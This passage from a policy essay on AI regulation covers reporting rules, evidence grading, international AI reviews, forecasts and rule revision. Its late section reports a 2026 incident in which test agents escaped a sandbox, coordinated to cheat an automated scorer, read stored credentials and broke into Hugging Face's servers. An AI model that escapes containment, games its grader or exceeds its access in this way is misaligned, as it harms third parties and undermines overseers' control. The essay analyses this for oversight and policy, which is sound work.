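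Publication can also reveal dangerous or valuable information. Casper and colleagues propose giving the public redacted documents and the authorities full ones. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information removed, justify the removal and keep the full version for five years. Sending everything to a government office makes that office an attractive target for spies. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive files at the company instead of keeping copies.

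People who want stricter rules make the strongest objection, which is that a government may collect reports because that is easier than acting on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law falls far short of the protection the public needs against catastrophic risks. If a quarterly summary revealed a serious danger from a model used inside a company, SB 53 would not let the Office of Emergency Services stop the company from using it. Ziosi and colleagues agree that lawmakers shouldn't stop at SB 53. Reporting is still worth having before stronger powers exist, but lawmakers should decide in advance which findings would lead them to create those powers.

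### Signs that a reporting rule is failing

A regulator can look for trouble without waiting for a disaster to expose it.

- **Outsiders find incidents that companies didn't report.** Suppose companies report 12 incidents in a year, journalists and researchers find ten, and three appear on both lists. Companies reported only three of the ten that outsiders found, or 30%. If that share holds generally, their 12 reports represent about 40 incidents. The true number is probably higher, because both groups notice the most dramatic cases.
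- **Reports arrive after the news does.** If companies usually file once a journalist has called, the rule isn't discovering anything.
- **The text hardly changes.** Two models with very different abilities should not have nearly identical risk summaries.
- **A measurement disappears.** When a company drops a test that its last three reports included, the regulator should ask for the latest result.
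- **The private version is more worrying than the public one.** A regulator that receives both can check whether the summary gives the same impression as the evidence.
- **Redactions grow.** Some growth is natural as models become more capable, but the company should be able to explain each new category.
- **Nobody reads the reports.** If an office with two analysts receives 3,000 reports a year, each analyst has little more than an hour for each one. The office needs more staff or a higher bar for reporting.
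- **No decision has changed.** After two years, officials should be able to name a test, a safeguard or a rule that is different because of something a company reported. If they can't, they should change the questions or drop the requirement.

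## Reviewing the evidence and revising the rules

Companies' reports, outside tests and incidents will often support different conclusions, so someone has to weigh them together before a government changes a rule. Medicine and climate science have established methods for this, which reviewers of AI evidence could adapt.

### How medicine grades evidence

Many medical guideline writers use GRADE, a system that an international group of doctors and researchers began developing in 2000. Reviewers start with a narrow question, such as whether a drug prevents deaths from heart attacks within five years. They collect the studies on that question and give the evidence an overall rating of high, moderate, low or very low.

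Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies were badly run, had too few participants, conflicted with each other, or covered different people or treatments from the ones in question. They also lower it if unfavourable results probably went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large or grows with the dose. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer would start at low, because nobody randomly assigned people to smoke, but would rise to high because heavy smokers had many times the usual risk.

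The Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI, shows how much an evidence rating depends on the question. The rating would start at high and fall to moderate if the question were whether the models of mid-2025 helped novices with those tasks, because the results were consistent with anything from a small hindrance to a large benefit. It would fall to low or very low if the question were whether today's models would help terrorists make a virus, because the models, the people and the task were all different. A minister should ask for the rating on the question that the law depends on.

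GRADE separates the quality of evidence from the strength of a recommendation. Weak evidence usually supports only a tentative recommendation, but the guidance makes exceptions, including for life-threatening situations and possible catastrophic harm. A low rating for the evidence therefore doesn't rule out a cheap measure against an AI catastrophe.

To use GRADE for AI, reviewers would need to know about the tests that companies ran but did not publish. They would also have to lower the rating of old studies whenever much better models appeared.

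### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, uses separate scales for *likelihood* and *confidence*. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, where "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Someone might give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads and an unknown horse a 50% chance of winning a two-horse race, but be far more confident in the estimate for the coin.

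In 2021 the IPCC projected that with very high emissions, sea level would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres, because scientists don't fully understand how ice sheets collapse. A city building a flood barrier needs to know both the likely range and the possible extreme. The AI companies that said in 2025 that they "could not rule out" their models helping with biological weapons were describing a possible outcome, but many readers thought they were describing a likely one.

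METR's October review of Anthropic in effect used both scales, since it judged the risk low but the evidence inadequate. AI reviewers could use both routinely. They should print the numbers beside the words, because experiments with IPCC sentences found that many readers take "very likely" to mean much less than 90%.

### Two international reviews of AI

Governments already have two international reviews of AI evidence, the *International AI Safety Report* and the work of the UN's scientific panel.

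| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park | A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Authors | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of all non-military AI |
| Review | Outside specialists, nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies, companies and campaign groups | No UN approval of findings, and lighter scrutiny for short briefs |
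| Support staff | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute | UN offices |
| Speed | Yearly | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| Policy advice | None | None |

Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the safety report's content, so the governments and companies that reviewed drafts could comment but not veto. The report lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers. Its contributors include prominent sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

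A yearly report can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's main measure gives higher figures because it requires success only half the time, but by May even its longest tasks were too short to measure the best models.

The UN panel can respond faster than the IPCC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* contrasts the panel's yearly reports with the IPCC's cycle of six to seven years. IPCC governments also approve each summary for policymakers, which is slow but makes the findings harder for them to disown. The UN panel gave up that advantage for speed and independence. It is less independent from industry than from governments, because four of its members work mainly for big American technology companies. The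 founding resolution also left the panel's working methods vague.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". It leaves out the objectives set by humans, which an earlier OECD definition mentioned, and he fears that laws based on the new wording will overlook developers. The panel's report does name design and deployment decisions as the main causes of one kind of harm, but legislators who copy the definition may leave that sentence out.

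Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so a minister who hears the same warning from both should not count it as two independent opinions. Not every UN statement is a finding of the panel. When the panel's first report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That was his political advice, as the panel doesn't recommend policies.

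### Disagreement that an average would hide

E-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes the first safety report, from 2025, on how experts disagreed about whether people might lose control of AI. Some found the idea implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. Averaging their opinions would have produced a view that few of them held.

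The choice of average can also decide a policy without anyone noticing. Suppose six experts put the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 0.02% and five put it at 2%, and a testing law is worth having if the probability is above 0.5%. The ordinary mean is 0.92%, which supports the law. The median is 0.02%, and the geometric mean, which forecasters often use for widely scattered estimates, is 0.16%, so neither supports it. The ordinary mean is the right choice for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct, but a government that uses it should state that assumption and publish all 11 estimates.

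It also helps to find out why people disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical of the risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They spent weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. Evidence from the next few years may therefore leave much of this disagreement unresolved, and a government that waits for consensus could wait indefinitely. Governments can still ask which measures each group would support.

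### Two forecasts with different dates

Two forecasts from 2026 seem to disagree by more than 20 years: the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June) and the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November).

| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | A panel of experts and superforecasters | The update's own authors |
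| When | April and May | Published 10 November |
| Milestone | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers |
| Assumption | The milestone arrives this century | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Answer | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters | Likely in 2027 |

The dates are not directly comparable. AI could replace the best AI researchers long before it outperformed lawyers, therapists and every other office profession, and a single occupation in which it lagged would delay the institute's milestone. The institute's panel also answered six months earlier, before much of the evidence that AI was speeding up AI research had appeared. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of that effect at one company. Its forecasters work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence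 than agreement among strangers.

Some of the disagreement is real, though. The AI Futures Project also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is in most ways at least as hard to reach as the institute's, yet its date is far earlier. Asking both groups the same question on the same day would show how much their forecasts differ.

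A government can act without deciding which forecast is right. If it thought the AI Futures Project had only a one in five chance of being right, and took 50% as the middle of that range, it would still face at least a 10% chance of such AI before 2028. That is high enough to justify preparing for it and reviewing the rules more often than every few years.

### Tools for revising rules

Fixed review dates make officials look at a rule even when nobody is complaining about it. The Montreal Protocol required a review at least every four years, and the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses the same interval for its general evaluations. That interval suits AI less well than it suited CFCs, because at METR's estimated pace since 2023, the length of tasks AI can complete would double 11 times in four years, a 2,000-fold increase. A law could require a yearly review, plus an extra one whenever a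 general capability index rises by a set amount.

**Expiry clauses** end a rule unless legislators renew it. They help most with burdensome restrictions that rest on weak evidence, but legislators can fall into renewing rules out of habit. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly and then made 14 of them permanent. An expiry clause is more useful if the regulator must publish evidence on whether the rule has worked before legislators decide whether to renew it. Light reporting duties probably should not expire, because a deadlocked legislature could let them lapse when officials needed the reports.

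**Delegated updates** let a regulator change technical details without a new law. The legislature could set the purpose and the acceptable level of risk, and let the regulator replace a test or adjust a compute threshold within limits. In the United States, the law has to grant this power clearly, because in 2024 courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

**Emergency powers** allow quick action on incomplete evidence. Since 1984, American officials have been able to ban a new drug temporarily if it poses an imminent hazard. In February 2018, they used this power to ban a whole group of fentanyl-related chemicals for two years. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025. An emergency order on an AI model should therefore have a short time limit, and regulators should have to produce new evidence to extend it.

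The conditions for loosening a rule need as much care as those for tightening it. From the mid-1980s until 2015, American rules permanently barred men from giving blood if they had had sex with another man since 1977. By the early 2000s, tests could detect HIV within about two weeks of infection, but the rule set no condition for ending the ban. The Food and Drug Administration didn't start asking all donors the same questions about recent behaviour until 2023.

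In the earlier example of a virology trigger, safeguards began at a score of 54 on a test with an error margin of 8 points. If they also ended at 54, random variation in scores could switch them on and off. To prevent this, the law could lift them only after two results in a row below 46. It could also include a rule for revising the trigger if the danger line was wrong. If new laboratory trials showed that the danger began at 80 instead of 70, the trigger should rise from 54 to 64.

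### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The test measured whether models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The company's technical report, published in August, gives this sequence.

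| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents begin leaving one another notes on a shared internal server |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through a flaw in the server, and an OpenAI team notices around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the server and shuts it down |
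| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8–9 July | Agents find new routes to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its agents, and announces this the next day |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

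METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated without payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

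Impossible tasks seem to have encouraged the cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Staff had to judge each warning as it came. A rule fixed in advance, such as stopping all similar work whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, would have applied on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

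### Poor security or bad training

The UN panel published its brief on the breach, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's announcement. The brief gives no probability for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives two explanations. The "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious possibility is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

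The timeline supports the security explanation. Agents shared one set of credentials, staff let a test continue after an alert, and tests resumed two days after the company found a serious compromise. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist, who said the agent had cheated to do what OpenAI asked and had not "gone rogue".

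However, better security would not have removed the models' tendency to cheat. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned environment, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue but later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

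This is good evidence that training produced unwanted behaviour, but weaker evidence that the agents had goals of their own, since most were trying to score better on a task OpenAI had given them. That explanation works least well for the agents that deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but not completely. If models attacked in one run out of ten without those protections, a hundredfold drop would still leave 1,000 attacks in a million similar tasks.

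The independent investigators could not determine how much was due to poor security, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well the safeguards worked. Soon after OpenAI announced the breach in July, METR had urged companies to log such incidents and examine the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those investigations should cover the safeguards as well as the agents' reasoning.

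In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the panel's emphasis on agents altogether. They argue that OpenAI's conduct caused the breach, that describing agents as if they had motives shifts the blame onto software, and that legal liability is already reason enough to act. They are right that ignoring the warnings was a human failure, and a court could hold OpenAI responsible whichever explanation is correct. But liability mostly applies after someone has been harmed, and a company that wants to avoid another breach still needs to know whether to change its network, its training or both.

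### How governments responded

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds protections against unintended system access, the promise closest to what went wrong in July.

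The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

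Deadlines came later. According to a December 2026 Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will audit against them.

The European Commission can go further, because it has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI since August. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents left test environments and hacked other systems. The cases could be difficult, because some lawyers think a research exemption applies to such testing, as The Next Web reported in October, and Constantin notes that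 Europe's reporting rules may not cover an internal model like the one that did most of the damage.

### The breach and the demands of 2024

The breach would have met some of the standards people set during the debate over SB 1047, but not others. Zoe Lofgren wanted evidence of mass casualties or weapons, and nobody was hurt. Gavin Newsom wanted empirical evidence, and the hacks of 2026 led him to order new safety rules. The 17 academics who asked for a "high evidentiary standard" before highly committal policies never defined either term, so nobody can say whether the breach met their standard.

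People would disagree about whether this incident meets Martin Casado's demand for a new class of risk. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, while Tucker and colleagues see a familiar failure of secure design.

The evidence is strong enough to justify rules that require reporting escapes, stopping tests after a warning and letting outsiders check the controls. These rules impose little burden, and detailed logs prove that the danger exists. A long ban on training capable models would need stronger evidence, because one well-documented breach isn't enough to estimate how often breaches happen or how much harm a ban would prevent.

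SB 1047 would have required developers to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours, including some in which a model acted without a user's request. It would also have required yearly independent audits from 2026. If Newsom had not vetoed the bill, OpenAI might have had to tell California's attorney general about its agents' behaviour, depending on whether officials judged that the behaviour increased the risk of catastrophe. The audits in the White House accord are a voluntary version of those the bill would have required.

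By early December the breach had changed voluntary promises and the use of existing law more than it had changed binding rules. The accord is voluntary, and the Commission's powers come from a 2024 EU law. California had moved closest to new binding rules, but in November it was still announcing its next steps.

Even these responses had other causes. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models, and The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The breach probably explains the accord's promise about unintended access and the Commission's interest in OpenAI. It explains the audits less well, since people had been proposing them for years. It doesn't explain when Europe's powers began, because the EU had set that date long before. Officials could make such judgments easier by recording, when they announce a measure, which evidence persuaded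 them and what they had planned to do without it.
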